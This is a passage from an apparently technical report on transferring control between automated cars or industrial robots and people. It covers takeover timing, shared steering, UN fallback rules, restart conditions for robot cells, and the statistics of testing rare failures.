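Drivers and workers have good reason to object to detailed monitoring, because the most useful signals can also be the most personal. In another simulator study, with 32 drivers, the AAA Foundation found that sweating was the best predictor of takeover performance, followed by heart rate. It also found models that learn about each individual promising. An employer could use such data to judge a worker's health or effort, and a worker who needs the job can't freely refuse to give it. A driver might worry that her insurer will see how often she looked away.

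A safe restart requires checking where people are, and the privacy objection doesn't rule this out. It is a reason against collecting heart rate or stress scores when a floor sensor would provide the necessary information. Where a camera is necessary, the system can process the images on the spot and keep only the result needed for the transfer. Accident investigators will sometimes want more than that, so the designer should decide beforehand what to keep, how long to keep it and who may see it.

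### Abrupt or gradual transfer

Most takeover experiments use an abrupt transfer, in which the car steers until the driver intervenes and then stops at once. With shared control, both steer for a while. One way to do this is to blend their commands:

steering = w × driver's input + (1 − w) × automation's input

Here w is the driver's share, which can rise from 0 to 1 during the transition. If it rises evenly over 5 seconds, it is 0.4 after 2 seconds. A driver who then turns the wheel by 20 degrees while the automation holds straight gets the effect of an 8-degree turn. This blending protects her if she jerks the wheel when startled, but it also weakens a swerve she needs to make.

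In haptic shared control, the automation instead applies a force to the steering wheel. The driver can feel which way the automation is steering and push against it, and the designer can design the force to weaken as the driver takes over.

van Dintel (2019), in *Highly Automated Driving*, compared haptic guidance with an abrupt transfer. Thirty people played a game on a screen while a simulated car drove at 100 km/h, then had 5 or 7 seconds to avoid a stationary vehicle. With guidance, they steered more steadily and moved clear of a collision course earlier. However, they passed closer to the stationary vehicle, and fought the guidance more when they had only 5 seconds.

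The guidance explains the closer passes fairly well. It always planned a 4-second lane change, but drivers with a 5-second time budget took about 2 seconds to react. That left about 3 seconds, so the car reached the obstacle before the guided lane change was complete. Guidance that adapts to the time available might do better.

Four collisions happened with the abrupt transfer and one with guidance, but this is weak evidence about the guidance because the drivers had failed to react in time. Van Dintel also replaced the results of each of those five takeovers with that driver's averages, which leaves the worst cases out of the comparison. A logging error gave drivers 5 seconds instead of 7 in 45 of the abrupt takeovers, which he reclassified as urgent.

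Shared control with a fixed half-and-half blend also gave mixed results. Zhou, Chai and colleagues, in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, had 32 drivers respond to a car in front that braked suddenly. In the urgent version, it braked at the same moment as the takeover request. Shared control improved the minimum time to collision by more than 0.2 seconds for 26 drivers, made little difference for five, and made things worse for one, who also reported a much higher workload. Despite the better average, several drivers crashed with shared control in the urgent version.

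Steering assistance seems most useful when the car starts the transfer. *Safe and Seamless Transfer of Control Authority* (Maggi, 2022) found in simulator experiments on non-urgent takeovers that strong assistance helped most in the first 5 seconds after the car's request. When drivers took over by choice, they were already engaged in steering, and they and the system sometimes steered against each other. In both cases, drivers needed about 10 seconds before they could handle a lane change, so keeping the car in its lane for 5 seconds doesn't make the driver ready to overtake.

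Flight instructors have a good argument against sharing control. In AOPA's *You have the flight controls*, the author warns that it confuses a student, and wants both pilots to know who is *not* supposed to be in control. The article describes a candidate in a practical exam whose hands and feet crept back to the controls until the other pilot could feel him flying too. A driver who feels the wheel resist may also wonder whether the car has detected something she missed or has made a mistake.

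Designers can reduce this confusion by making shared steering a short, announced part of the transition. The car should show when shared steering begins and ends, and the driver should always be able to overpower the system. Van Dintel's system could stay in shared mode until the driver switched it off, which makes the end of the transfer harder to identify. For Level 2 assistance, the UN rules published on EUR-Lex leave the driver responsible throughout, but she may still not know what the car is about to do.

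There is much less need for a gradual transfer when restarting a robot, because the arm can stand still while control passes from one party to the other. A gradual transfer is more useful when a robot passes a heavy part to a person. The gripper can loosen as the person takes the weight, and tighten again if the part starts to slip. The robot should withdraw its arm only after the person has moved clear.

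## Planning for a person who does not respond

A driver who has fainted can't respond to a takeover request, however loud, and a worker whose sleeve is caught in a robot's gripper can't obey a warning to step back. The designer therefore has to decide what the machine does when the person doesn't respond, and that fallback must not depend on them doing anything.

Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues (2021), in *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration*, set two requirements for a robot cell that work well as a general test. If the operator eventually reacts to a hazard, the robot should resume work as far as possible. If the operator never reacts, there should still be no accident, so the reaction should affect only how soon work resumes.

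### From the request to a standstill

UN Regulation No. 157 specifies when a Level 3 lane-keeping system must ask the driver to take over. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, it must ask early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. It must ask as soon as it detects an unplanned event, such as roadworks or a load falling off a lorry, or a fault that stops it from meeting the regulation's requirements.

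The car keeps driving after the take-over request. It may slow down, but it is generally not allowed to stop unless something is in the way. If the driver doesn't take over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. A manufacturer may give the driver longer if the road ahead allows it.

During the manoeuvre, the car should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h it is travelling at 36.1 metres per second, so a stop at that limit takes:

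time = 36.1 ÷ 4 = 9.0 seconds

distance = 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) = 163 metres

If the car holds its speed until the manoeuvre begins and then brakes evenly in its lane, an ignored request looks like this:

| Time after request | Distance covered | Speed | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 130 km/h | Makes the request |
| 4 s | 144 m | 130 km/h | Must have made the request more insistent by now |
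| 10 s | 361 m | 130 km/h | Switches on the hazard lights and starts to brake |
| 13 s | 451 m | 87 km/h | Continues to brake |
| 19 s | 524 m | 0 km/h | Stands still and switches the system off |

This car would have to make its request at least 524 metres before a planned exit. If it brakes more gently, at 2 metres per second squared, the distance rises to 687 metres.

After a severe failure, such as a loss of power, failing brakes or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, the car may start the manoeuvre at once instead of waiting 10 seconds, and it may brake harder than 4 metres per second squared. The manufacturer has to declare in advance which failures it will treat this way. The car may also brake harder very briefly to jolt the driver into paying attention.

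An imminent collision calls for an emergency manoeuvre instead. The United Nations defines a collision as imminent if the car can't avoid it by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. The car keeps control and brakes as hard as it needs to, or swerves if that is at least as safe, without waiting for the driver.

The car must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or before a blocked lane from any speed at which the system may operate. If a driver ignores a request to take over because of a crash ahead, the car should therefore stop behind the crash. The time budgets discussed earlier still matter, because a driver who takes over late may interrupt a stop that the car would have completed.

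A minimal risk manoeuvre ends only when the car comes to a standstill or the driver switches the system off. A driver who wakes up halfway through may therefore take over a car that is braking firmly with its hazard lights on, which is the kind of takeover Monkhouse warned about.

These rules come from the version in force since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs mentions no change to the 10-second wait or the braking limit in its summaries of four later supplements. The newer Regulation No. 185 has its own fallback requirements, which a UN working party was still amending shortly before the regulation was adopted, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

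### Where the car should stop

A car that stops in its lane becomes the kind of obstacle the Ford hit in San Antonio. Hazard lights help only if the next driver is looking. Suppose she approaches at 130 km/h and realises at 150 metres that the car ahead is stationary. If she can brake at 8 metres per second squared on a dry road, she needs 81 metres to stop, which leaves her 1.9 seconds to react. On a wet road where she can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, she has about half a second.

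The danger is much smaller in a queue, where everyone behind is already driving slowly. The original regulation covered only speeds up to 60 km/h, from which a car can stop in about 35 metres at the same braking limit. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the 2022 amendment that raised the maximum to 130 km/h also added rules on lane changes and minimal risk manoeuvres. A system that operates above 60 km/h must now be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

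The car has to choose the stopping place that reduces risk the most in the circumstances. This may be a hard shoulder, an emergency refuge, the ground beside the road, the slowest lane or its own lane. If the shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop on the lane marking.

Getting to the shoulder has its own risks, and the United Nations accepts somewhat more of them than in an ordinary lane change:

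| | Ordinary lane change | Lane change during a minimal risk manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest braking the car should impose on an approaching vehicle | 3.0 m/s² | 3.7 m/s² |
| Smallest gap to that vehicle, as time travelled by the automated car | 1.0 s | 0.5 s towards a slower lane or the shoulder, otherwise 1.0 s |
| The same gap at 100 km/h | 28 m | 14 m, otherwise 28 m |

These limits apply where national traffic rules don't set more specific ones. The car normally also has to wait 3 seconds after the manoeuvre starts before changing lanes. It uses its indicator during the lane change, then switches the hazard lights back on.

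Braking can conflict with changing lanes. A car that brakes at the regulation's limit of 4 metres per second squared for those 3 seconds slows from 130 to 87 km/h, and it may then have to cross a lane of much faster traffic. It would often be better to stay close to the speed of the next lane until the car has moved over. The regulation allows this because the limit is a maximum, so the car can brake more gently.

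A failed sensor may also prevent the car from reaching the shoulder. If the camera or radar that monitors the next lane has failed, the car can't detect whether that lane is clear. Designers should check that the faults most likely to trigger the fallback don't also keep the car from reaching the safest stopping place.

For a predictable problem, the best alternative may be to ask the person much earlier to take over. If the automated stretch ends in 5 km, the car could plan to stop at a service area if the driver doesn't respond. But if she is ill, a longer drive also delays help, so the car would need a way to call for it.

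### Stopping a robot and starting it again

A robot in a cell can usually make a protective stop without endangering anyone behind it. One sensor is enough to trigger the stop, and a false alarm loses only some production time. Restarting is harder because the control system needs good evidence that everyone has left the cell, and a mistake could kill someone. Someone may also have moved the part while the robot was stopped.

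A spot-welding cell at a UK company shows how the conditions for restarting can vary with the hazard. Researchers at the universities of York and Sheffield used it as a case study and built a replica in Sheffield. An operator outside the cell puts metal parts on a shared workbench. A robot arm carries each part to a spot welder, holds it during welding and brings it back. A light barrier detects when a person reaches across the bench, and a laser range finder measures how close anyone inside the cell is to the welder.

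Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots*, give the following responses:

| Critical event | Mitigation | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and robot use the workbench at the same time | Robot makes a monitored stop | Operator has left the workbench |
| Operator approaches the workbench while the robot is elsewhere | Robot switches to power and force limiting if it brings a part to the bench | Operator has left the workbench |
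| Operator is inside the cell while the robot is moving or the welder is active | Welder switches off; robot switches to speed and separation monitoring | Operator has left and acknowledged a safety message |
| Operator is close to the welding spot while the robot and welder are working | Welder switches off; robot makes a monitored stop | Operator has left and acknowledged the message, and someone has completed a reset procedure |

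The conditions for restarting become stricter the further the operator has gone into the cell. The robot can resume once an operator pulls an arm back from the bench, but after someone has stood next to the welder, a restart requires an empty cell and two deliberate steps. The welder has to switch off in the last two cases because slowing the robot does not protect the operator from sparks.

In the 2021 paper, Gleirscher and colleagues left out the acknowledgement for someone inside the cell, so the robot may resume when the sensors indicate that the person has left. This saves a step but is less safe than the earlier version, because the person could be crouching where the laser can't reach, and nobody has confirmed that they left.

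### Deriving a safety controller

The table covers each event separately, but several can happen at once. The operator might reach across the bench and then walk into the cell while the robot is still responding to the reach. An engineer who writes the control rules by hand could easily overlook such a combination.

Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, have software search for the rules instead. They describe the cell as a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability of each result. The engineer supplies:

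- what the robot, the welder and the operator can do, and when
- the critical events, with the ways to mitigate each one and to resume afterwards
- the probabilities of human errors, sensor faults and accidents
- scores for risk, productivity, disruption, effort and nuisance to the operator

One of their tools, YAP, turns the list of hazards into part of the model. Another program, the probabilistic model checker PRISM, works through every situation the model can reach and calculates the probability of the outcomes the engineer asks about. It also selects a policy, which specifies the action to take in each situation. For example, the engineer might ask for the most productive policy that keeps risk below a set level. The controller is the part of the policy that determines when to stop, slow down or resume.

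The engineer first checks that each hazard can occur in the model, since otherwise a proof that the controller handles it would be meaningless. Other checks establish whether the controller responds to every detected hazard, whether the cell can finish its work afterwards, and whether the probability of avoiding an accident is high enough.

Gleirscher and Calinescu tested seven versions of the model, adding one critical event each time. The smallest had 322 states and the larger ones more than 21,000, but PRISM never needed more than about 54 seconds to find a policy. They measured accident freedom, the probability that no accident happens before the cell is safe again, starting from situations in which the controller has already sensed a hazard:

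| What the search favoured | Models with 100% average accident freedom | Lowest average |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use of the safety controller, to approximate the operator's worst behaviour | 4 of 7 | 29% |
| Productivity | 3 of 7 | 71% |
| Best use of the controller, judged by effort and nuisance | 6 of 7 | 98% |

The choice of goal matters, because when the search favoured productivity, four of the seven models included at least one hazardous situation that was certain to lead to an accident. The good results in the last row depend partly on the assumption, usually a reasonable one, that the controller acts before the operator does. The score also leaves out anyone the sensors have missed.

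The extended study by Gleirscher and colleagues compared the cell with and without a controller for three of the critical events. The controller reduced the average chance of an accident from 13% to 3%, but in the worst situation the chance remained 37%. Lower risk generally meant lower productivity.

They then ran the controller in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the cell, where it passed all 100 tests with one operator. In another scenario, one operator reached across the bench while another walked to the welder. The controller dealt with the danger to the first operator but neither identified nor mitigated the danger to the second, because the model allowed for only one person. At Ajin, several people were in the cell when the robot started.

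The probabilities are also uncertain, because Gleirscher and Calinescu couldn't collect data from the factory and had to use their best guesses. They assumed a 10% chance that the operator enters while knowing that the robot and welder are active, a 5% chance that the range finder misses him, and a 20% chance of an accident if it does. If he had 1,000 opportunities to enter, he would do so 100 times, the sensor would miss him on five of those, and one of the five would end in an accident. In *YAP*, a guide to the software, Gleirscher (2020) instead assumes that the operator enters 20% of the time when he isn't allowed to, which would double the number of accidents.

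The method is therefore more useful for comparing controllers than for predicting injuries. Gleirscher and Calinescu assume that trained operators make realistic mistakes but don't act maliciously. Someone who blocks a sensor with a piece of card to keep production going isn't malicious either, but the results cover this behaviour only if the model includes it.

In *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems*, Gleirscher and Peleska (2021) point out that the guarantee holds only if the probabilities are conservative. The finished controller also needs rigorous testing, since engineers can introduce errors when they translate the model into working software. In *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*, Stefanakos, Calinescu and Douthwaite (2022) applied the approach to a mobile cobot in a prototype cell, which shows that it isn't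 limited to fixed arms.

### When standing still is dangerous

A protective stop is a good fallback only if the robot is harmless when it stands still. An arm that has clamped someone against a bench is still dangerous after it stops. The person may be unable to speak or reach a button, so releasing them can't depend on their response.

Reversing the arm a short way along its path will often free a trapped person, but if the gripper has caught a sleeve, the arm may pull the person with it. Releasing the brakes by hand can also make things worse if the arm sinks under its own weight. The designer has to work out how to free a person from each place where the arm could trap someone, and colleagues need to be able to do this without instructions from the trapped person.

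A robot that has stopped can still drop its load. In the flywheel-cover cell, the robot might stop with the 20 kg cover 1.5 metres above the floor. If the gripper needs power to hold on and the power fails, the cover hits the floor at about 5.4 metres per second. The gripper should therefore stay closed without power, and stopping the arm must not open it. Even then, someone has to lower the cover onto a support before anyone works underneath.

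A balancing humanoid can't simply switch off its motors, because it needs them to stay upright. If a 70 kg humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor falls over, it releases up to about 620 joules, roughly twice the energy of the dropped flywheel cover. If it is 1.7 metres tall, it can hit someone standing 1.7 metres from its feet, so the protective distance has to allow for its height.

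The robot could keep its balance while standing still, but only while its power, sensors and control software work. It could also lower itself so that it has less far to fall. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a new humanoid from Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. This movement could still hurt someone who is already close or has a hand near the robot's joints, so the robot needs to start kneeling while the person is some distance away.

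*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that research on physical safety includes ways to handle falls, but that key safety standards lag behind the technology. Some workplaces already use balancing robots, but BSI, the British standards body, explains that the existing standard for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and that the one for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots.

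ISO is writing a standard for industrial robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced. The first part, on the robots themselves, has reached the committee draft stage, when members of the responsible committee comment on the text. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, gives a start date of July 2025 and a three-year timeline. On that schedule, the standard will appear in about mid-2028, after a wider vote.

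The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A second part will cover how companies install and use the robots. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are controlled only by an operator. It may therefore be unclear which rules apply after a remote operator takes over a humanoid that normally walks by itself.

### Should the machine ask at all?

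One could argue that a car that can stop safely without the driver's response should never issue a takeover request. The request may startle the driver into a bad manoeuvre, and a designer who relies on her response may put too little effort into the fallback. Bainbridge's argument that people can't deal with failures that unfold within seconds also supports this view, and a Level 4 car already needs no response from the driver.

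One reply is that a fallback can be acceptable without being the best outcome. If 980 out of 1,000 drivers take over before a motorway exit and drive on, only 20 cars have to stop. If the cars never ask, all 1,000 have to stop somewhere. The comparison depends on two risks. Let p be the share of drivers who respond, T the risk of a crash when a driver takes over, and M the risk when the car performs its fallback:

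risk if the car asks = p × T + (1 − p) × M

risk if it doesn't ask = M

If waiting for an answer doesn't make the fallback more dangerous, asking the driver to take over is safer whenever the crash risk after a takeover (T) is smaller than that of the fallback (M). The share of drivers who respond affects only the size of the benefit. Suppose M is 5 crashes per million and T is 2. If 98% of drivers respond, asking reduces the risk to about 2.1 per million. But if the drivers are drowsy and T is 10, asking raises the risk to 9.9, and an alarm that gets more of them to respond raises it further.

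This suggests that the car should ask an alert driver to take over before a planned exit, but should not hand the steering to someone who has just woken up. The takeover request that UN rules require for an unresponsive driver is still a sensible way to wake her, since she may need to get out or call for help. But the car should probably keep control until it has stopped, unless she gives better evidence that she is ready to drive than a hand on the wheel and a glance at the road.

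Waiting can also make the fallback worse. A car that is losing its brakes should not wait 10 seconds for an answer, so the regulation allows it to start the fallback immediately. But a severe failure may damage the fallback itself, and then an alert driver could be the only protection left. A designer who wants to remove the takeover request has to show that the fallback still works after the faults that would trigger it.

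In a robot cell, a robot that is about to hit someone should stop without asking, because it gains nothing by waiting for the person to move. The case for restarting without asking is much weaker. The robot can reasonably resume automatically when an operator has only reached across the bench and pulled his arm back. Once people have walked into the cell, it has to ask for confirmation before restarting, and if nobody answers, it should stay stopped.

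## Testing the transfer and arguing that it is safe

After setting the margins, designing the exchange and planning a fallback, a designer still has to find out whether they work. No single test is enough, because tests that are safe to run leave out some of what makes a hand-over dangerous, and the most realistic tests seldom include a dangerous moment.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves out |
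|---|---|---|
| Driving simulator | Which design works better in situations too dangerous for a road | Real danger, and often the feeling of motion |
| Test track | How people handle a real car in a staged hazard | Real traffic and months of routine use |
| Road data | How often requests occur and how ordinary owners respond | Most rare hazards, which nobody may stage on a public road |
| Virtual reality for a robot cell | Where people walk, look and reach near an arm moving at full speed | The weight of a part and the force of a contact |
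| Formal model | Every sequence of events that the model allows | Anything the analyst left out, often including exact timing |
| Traffic simulation | How many transfers together affect the surrounding traffic | What an individual driver notices or believes |

In virtual reality, an operator of the flywheel-cover cell could restart a simulated robot while a simulated colleague crouched behind the engine. The designer would learn whether the operator looks before pressing the button, and nobody could get hurt. But the operator would not be tired from moving 20 kg covers, and might be bolder around an arm that can't hit him. Such a trial is probably better for deciding where to put a button than for estimating how often workers come too close to the robot.

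### What a simulator leaves out

Nearly all the takeover times discussed earlier come from simulators. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describes a typical design, in which the takeover request came 30 to 60 seconds into each session, always on a straight road to reduce simulator sickness. On a real motorway, a driver may have been reading for an hour when the request comes, and the car may be in a bend.

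*Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) acknowledges that a crash in a simulator has no real consequences for the driver, although its participants reacted quickly enough to suggest that they took the task seriously. Some could predict roughly when the request to take over would come, so drivers on real roads might react more slowly.

People in a test respond faster because they expect a request to take control, but they may also be more careless because they are in no danger. A designer can't correct for both biases by adding a fixed number of seconds to the measured times. A comparison between two designs is more trustworthy than the absolute times, because the biases affect both designs in much the same way.

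Some hazards can't be tested in a simple simulator. *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (2025) used a static simulator with a gaming steering wheel, in which drivers could not feel the car move. This is a sensible way to study drivers who trust the system too much, because testing them on a road would be dangerous, but it would be a poor way to study Monkhouse's example of a car that hands over while braking, because a real driver would feel the braking.

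### An early and a late request on a test track

Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time!*, tested takeovers in a real car on a track near Gothenburg. They analysed data from 48 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. A hidden driver in the back seat controlled the car during the automated phases, so the car seemed to drive itself. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary balloon car about 3 seconds ahead.

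One group got a takeover request 18 seconds before they would reach the balloon car, and another got it 9 seconds before. Both groups switched off the automation by holding down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds. A third group steered the car themselves with adaptive cruise control on and got no request.

| | Cruise control | Late request | Early request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 15 | 17 | 16 |
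| Mean time from request to a hand on the wheel | – | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| Mean time from request to automation off | – | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Drivers who saw the balloon car before the vehicle in front moved away | 15 | 6 | 12 |
| Mean time left when they began to steer round it | 2.8 s | 2.5 s | 3.2 s |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Drivers with the early request took about as long to get ready as the others, so they had most of the extra 9 seconds left to look at the road. Pipkorn and colleagues estimated a difference of 0.6 seconds between the groups, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 1.8. A 2019 review by McDonald and colleagues, based largely on simulator studies, had suggested a larger difference, with each extra second of time budget adding 0.27 seconds to takeover time, or 2.4 seconds here.

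The drivers also controlled the car better than the simulator studies suggest. In Gold and colleagues' simulator experiment, accelerations after a takeover were two to three times as high as in manual driving. On the track, the late-request group's peak accelerations were only about 1.2 times those of the cruise-control group.

The experiments differed in more than the vehicle, so their results don't establish that simulators exaggerate the problem. In most simulator studies, the request to take over comes when the hazard appears, often with 7 seconds to go. On the track, even the late request came 6 seconds before the vehicle in front moved away, and every driver had taken over by then. A fair comparison would use the same request and hazard in a simulator and a car. The track experiment does show that people can drive almost normally after a takeover if they have time to get ready before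 they have to respond to the hazard.

Part of the early group's advantage came from the shape of the track. The balloon car was briefly visible over a crest, from about 11 to 8 seconds before the drivers reached it. Drivers who got the early request had already been given 7 seconds to look up, while the late request came when the car was almost out of view. An early request would probably help less on a road where drivers could not yet see the obstacle.

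The absence of crashes is also less reassuring than it looks. Three drivers in the early group needed at least 10 seconds to switch off the automation. Two of them fumbled the buttons, and the third had her feet up on the seat and a phone and notebook to put away. Pipkorn and colleagues think that all three would probably have reacted too late, or even crashed, with only 9 seconds. If they would have been equally slow in either group, there was only about a one in ten chance that all three would end up in the early group.

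In an earlier study by Victor and colleagues with the same hazard, about a third of the drivers crashed after supervising a nearly perfect Level 2 system for 30 minutes. The drivers got no warning, and those who crashed had expected the car to act. On the track, the takeover request may have prevented this misunderstanding. But the cruise-control drivers also got no warning and didn't crash, presumably because they were steering and knew it. Knowing who is steering may therefore matter more than the warning.

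These drivers had practised the takeover several times, knew that a request could come and had two other people in the car. The only other traffic was the vehicle in front. Only data from ordinary owners on public roads can show how well people take over after months of uneventful trips.

### Combining the car's failures with the driver's

A Level 3 system can also fail without issuing a takeover request. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this in a simulator with 72 volunteers. After excluding invalid sessions, they analysed data from 50 of them, aged 19 to 39. Each volunteer made four drives of about five minutes, with and without warnings, in light and heavy traffic. At some point in each drive, the automated car began to follow the vehicle in front too closely. On the drives with warnings, a message to brake appeared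 when the time to collision fell below 5 seconds.

UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems*, a summary of the project, gives a collision probability of 6% with warnings and up to 52% without. These figures apply only once the car has started to tailgate. To estimate the risk of a trip, an analyst also needs to know how often the car fails and how often the warning works:

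crash risk per trip = chance of failure × (share warned × 0.06 + share not warned × 0.52)

Suppose the car fails like this once in 100,000 trips and warns the driver in 90% of those cases. The risk is about 1.1 crashes per million trips, and almost half of it comes from the 10% of failures without a warning. If the warning works in 99% of cases, the risk falls to about 0.65 per million. Calculations like this can help a designer decide whether to improve the warning or the automation first.

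The formula treats the parts as independent, but heavy rain can both block a camera's view and make it harder for the driver to see the road. A Bayesian network can represent this shared cause in a diagram where arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of its probabilities given its causes. One arrow would run from rain to camera failure and another from rain to the driver's response.

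The factors in such a network come from human reliability analysis, a field that developed many of its methods for nuclear control rooms. In *Exploring Performance-Shaping Factors for Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving System Operations*, Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2024) adapted the field's list of influences on human error to driving. The list includes the driver's attention, fatigue, experience and tolerance of risk, along with traffic, weather and any other task the driver is doing. They describe the automation in the same terms, with a worn sensor or a shortage of computing power as the counterpart to fatigue. The parallel is loose, but it encourages an analyst to look for conditions that impair both parties at once. Drivers, unlike control-room operators, have probably had no training in working with the system.

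Liao, Qiao and colleagues, in *A human reliability analysis method based on STPA-IDAC and BN-SLIM*, also use a Bayesian network for Level 3 takeovers. To find possible errors, they first use STPA and a model of how operators take in information, decide and act. They then calculate how likely those errors are.

It is too early to rely on the absolute numbers from these models, because the 2026 paper still lists building and validating the complete network as future work. UC Davis does describe the network as effective, and Correa-Jullian's dissertation, *Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving Systems*, describes its causal model as experimentally validated.

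The experiment also reduced the share of drivers who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle from 74% to 28%. Someone who has just seen the car fail on three drives in a row will watch it more closely on the fourth than an owner whose car has never failed, so repeated trials like these probably underestimate complacency.

### When many cars hand over at once

A takeover can go well for the driver and still disrupt the traffic behind. Alms and Wagner (2026), in *Investigating Traffic Effects of Control Transitions in Level 3 Conditional Driving*, simulated a German motorway with a zone where every Level 3 car had to hand over to its driver. After requesting a takeover, the car could slow down to open a gap in front. Drivers took over after 7 seconds on average, with fewer than 3% taking longer than 10 seconds, and then drove slightly worse for a short time.

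One car slowing down makes little difference, but in dense traffic the cars behind have to slow down too. If one of them then gets its own request, it has to slow down even more to open a gap, so the disturbance grows as it travels back along the queue.

The road's capacity barely fell when up to 10% of vehicles were automated. It was clearly lower at 20% and kept falling as the share rose. Conflicts between vehicles were most frequent when 20 to 40% were automated. Automated cars did not change lanes while preparing to hand over control, so the extra lane changes came mainly from vehicles reacting to them.

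Alms and Wagner also tried spreading the requests along the zone, so that the cars didn't all hand over at its end. This reduced the lost capacity and the conflicts, but didn't eliminate either. Some drivers had to take over earlier than necessary, so they spent less time in automated mode.

The conflict counts reflect disturbed traffic more than near-crashes, because the thresholds were low. One of the two measures counted any case in which a vehicle would have had to brake at 0.2 metres per second squared or more, which is very gentle. The results also depend on the assumption that cars slow down after a request. Even so, a test with one car on an empty track would not reveal this problem, so anyone assessing a Level 3 system should ask where many cars are likely to hand over control at the same time.

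### Searching for unsafe sequences in a robot cell

It is hard to think of everything people might do in a robot cell. In *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems*, Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) used software to search for dangerous sequences of human actions. This search looks for ways a worker could be harmed, whereas Gleirscher and colleagues had used formal models to find safe rules for the robot.

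In their first example, a worker fetches a part, places it in front of the robot, walks to a control panel and starts the robot. A laser scanner stops the robot if he comes close, but he can press a button to override the scanner and inspect the work. The researchers admit that a real cell is unlikely to have such a button, but they added it to see whether the search would find the danger.

The search has two layers. The first is a formal model that lists what the worker can do and which modes the robot can be in. It classes a situation as unsafe if the robot is running while the worker is in the shared space. The model leaves out timing, so it covers both a robot that stops before the worker arrives and one that stops after. For sequences of up to ten events, it produced 22 unsafe patterns of behaviour. In one, the worker starts the robot with the scanner overridden, fetches a part and puts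 it down in front of the running robot.

The second layer replays the worker's actions in a three-dimensional simulation. The simulated robot responds by itself, so its stopping time now matters. If the worker walks in quickly enough, the arm is still moving when he reaches it.

With 500 simulation runs for each method, the two-layer search found more unsafe sequences than two methods that searched only in simulation. In a second, more complicated cell, the simulation confirmed 55 sequences as unsafe. The formal model flagged 44 of these and missed the other 11, a fifth of the total. It also flagged 39 sequences that were harmless in simulation.

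In some of the missed sequences, the worker was bent over the workpiece and pressed the start button with his elbow, and the robot hit his head. The formal model didn't represent his body in enough detail to include this, and even an exhaustive search covers only what its model includes. The simulation is also limited because its risk score, like Katranis and colleagues' hazard score, ignores slow movements that could clamp a hand.

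### How often a rare error happens

An unsafe sequence matters more if people have many opportunities to carry it out. Suppose that a robot cell, similar to the one on the moving line, has two transfers in each one-minute cycle. The error rates in this example are illustrative.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers in an eight-hour shift | 60 × 8 × 2 | 960 |
| Errors, at one in 10,000 transfers | 960 ÷ 10,000 | 0.096 per shift, or about one every 10 shifts |
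| Errors that the safeguard fails to catch, at one in 1,000 | 0.096 ÷ 1,000 | About one every 10,400 shifts |
| The same in 100 such cells | 100 × 0.000096 | About one every 104 shifts |

Multiplying the error rate by the safeguard's failure rate is valid only if the failure rate is the rate *when someone makes an error*. In the moving-line cell, the operator mutes the scanner with a switch on his own tool, so a mistake with the switch can also disable the protection. If the safeguard fails in one error out of ten, a single cell will have an uncaught error about every 104 shifts. Not every uncaught error injures someone, because a person also has to be in the robot's path.

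A driver who makes two trips a day, with one takeover on each, makes 730 transfers a year. At the same error rate, she makes a mistake about once every 14 years, much less often than in the robot cell. However, a mistake at 130 km/h can kill several people, and stopping the car may not remove the danger. Across 100,000 such cars, there would be about 20 errors a day.

Small trials are unlikely to find failures this rare. If each transfer fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n transfers is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3 ÷ p. To be 95% confident that failures occur no more than once in 10,000 transfers, a tester needs about 30,000 transfers without a failure. The robot cell would reach that number in 31 shifts, and 100 drivers would reach it in 150 days. At the same confidence level, the 33 takeovers without a crash on the Gothenburg track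 are compatible with a crash rate of up to almost 9%.

To test whether the operator and safeguard fail together in no more than one in 10 million transfers, the tester would need 30 million transfers, or about 31,000 shifts. It is more practical to measure the operator's errors and test the safeguard separately, then show why the two are unlikely to fail together. The tester also needs several operators, because thousands of transfers by one experienced operator are little evidence of how a new one would perform.

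The conditions in which takeovers are tested matter as much as the number of tests. *CUBICS* (2026) reviews researchers' arguments that driving enough miles to prove safety is infeasible, and that developers should organise evidence by situation and by how often each situation occurs. For example, if 1 in 100,000 takeovers fails in dry weather and 1 in 1,000 fails in heavy rain, and 5% of all takeovers happen in heavy rain, the overall failure rate is about 6 in 100,000, and most failures happen in the rain. A trial in dry weather alone would underestimate the overall rate about sixfold.

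### A safety case for one restart

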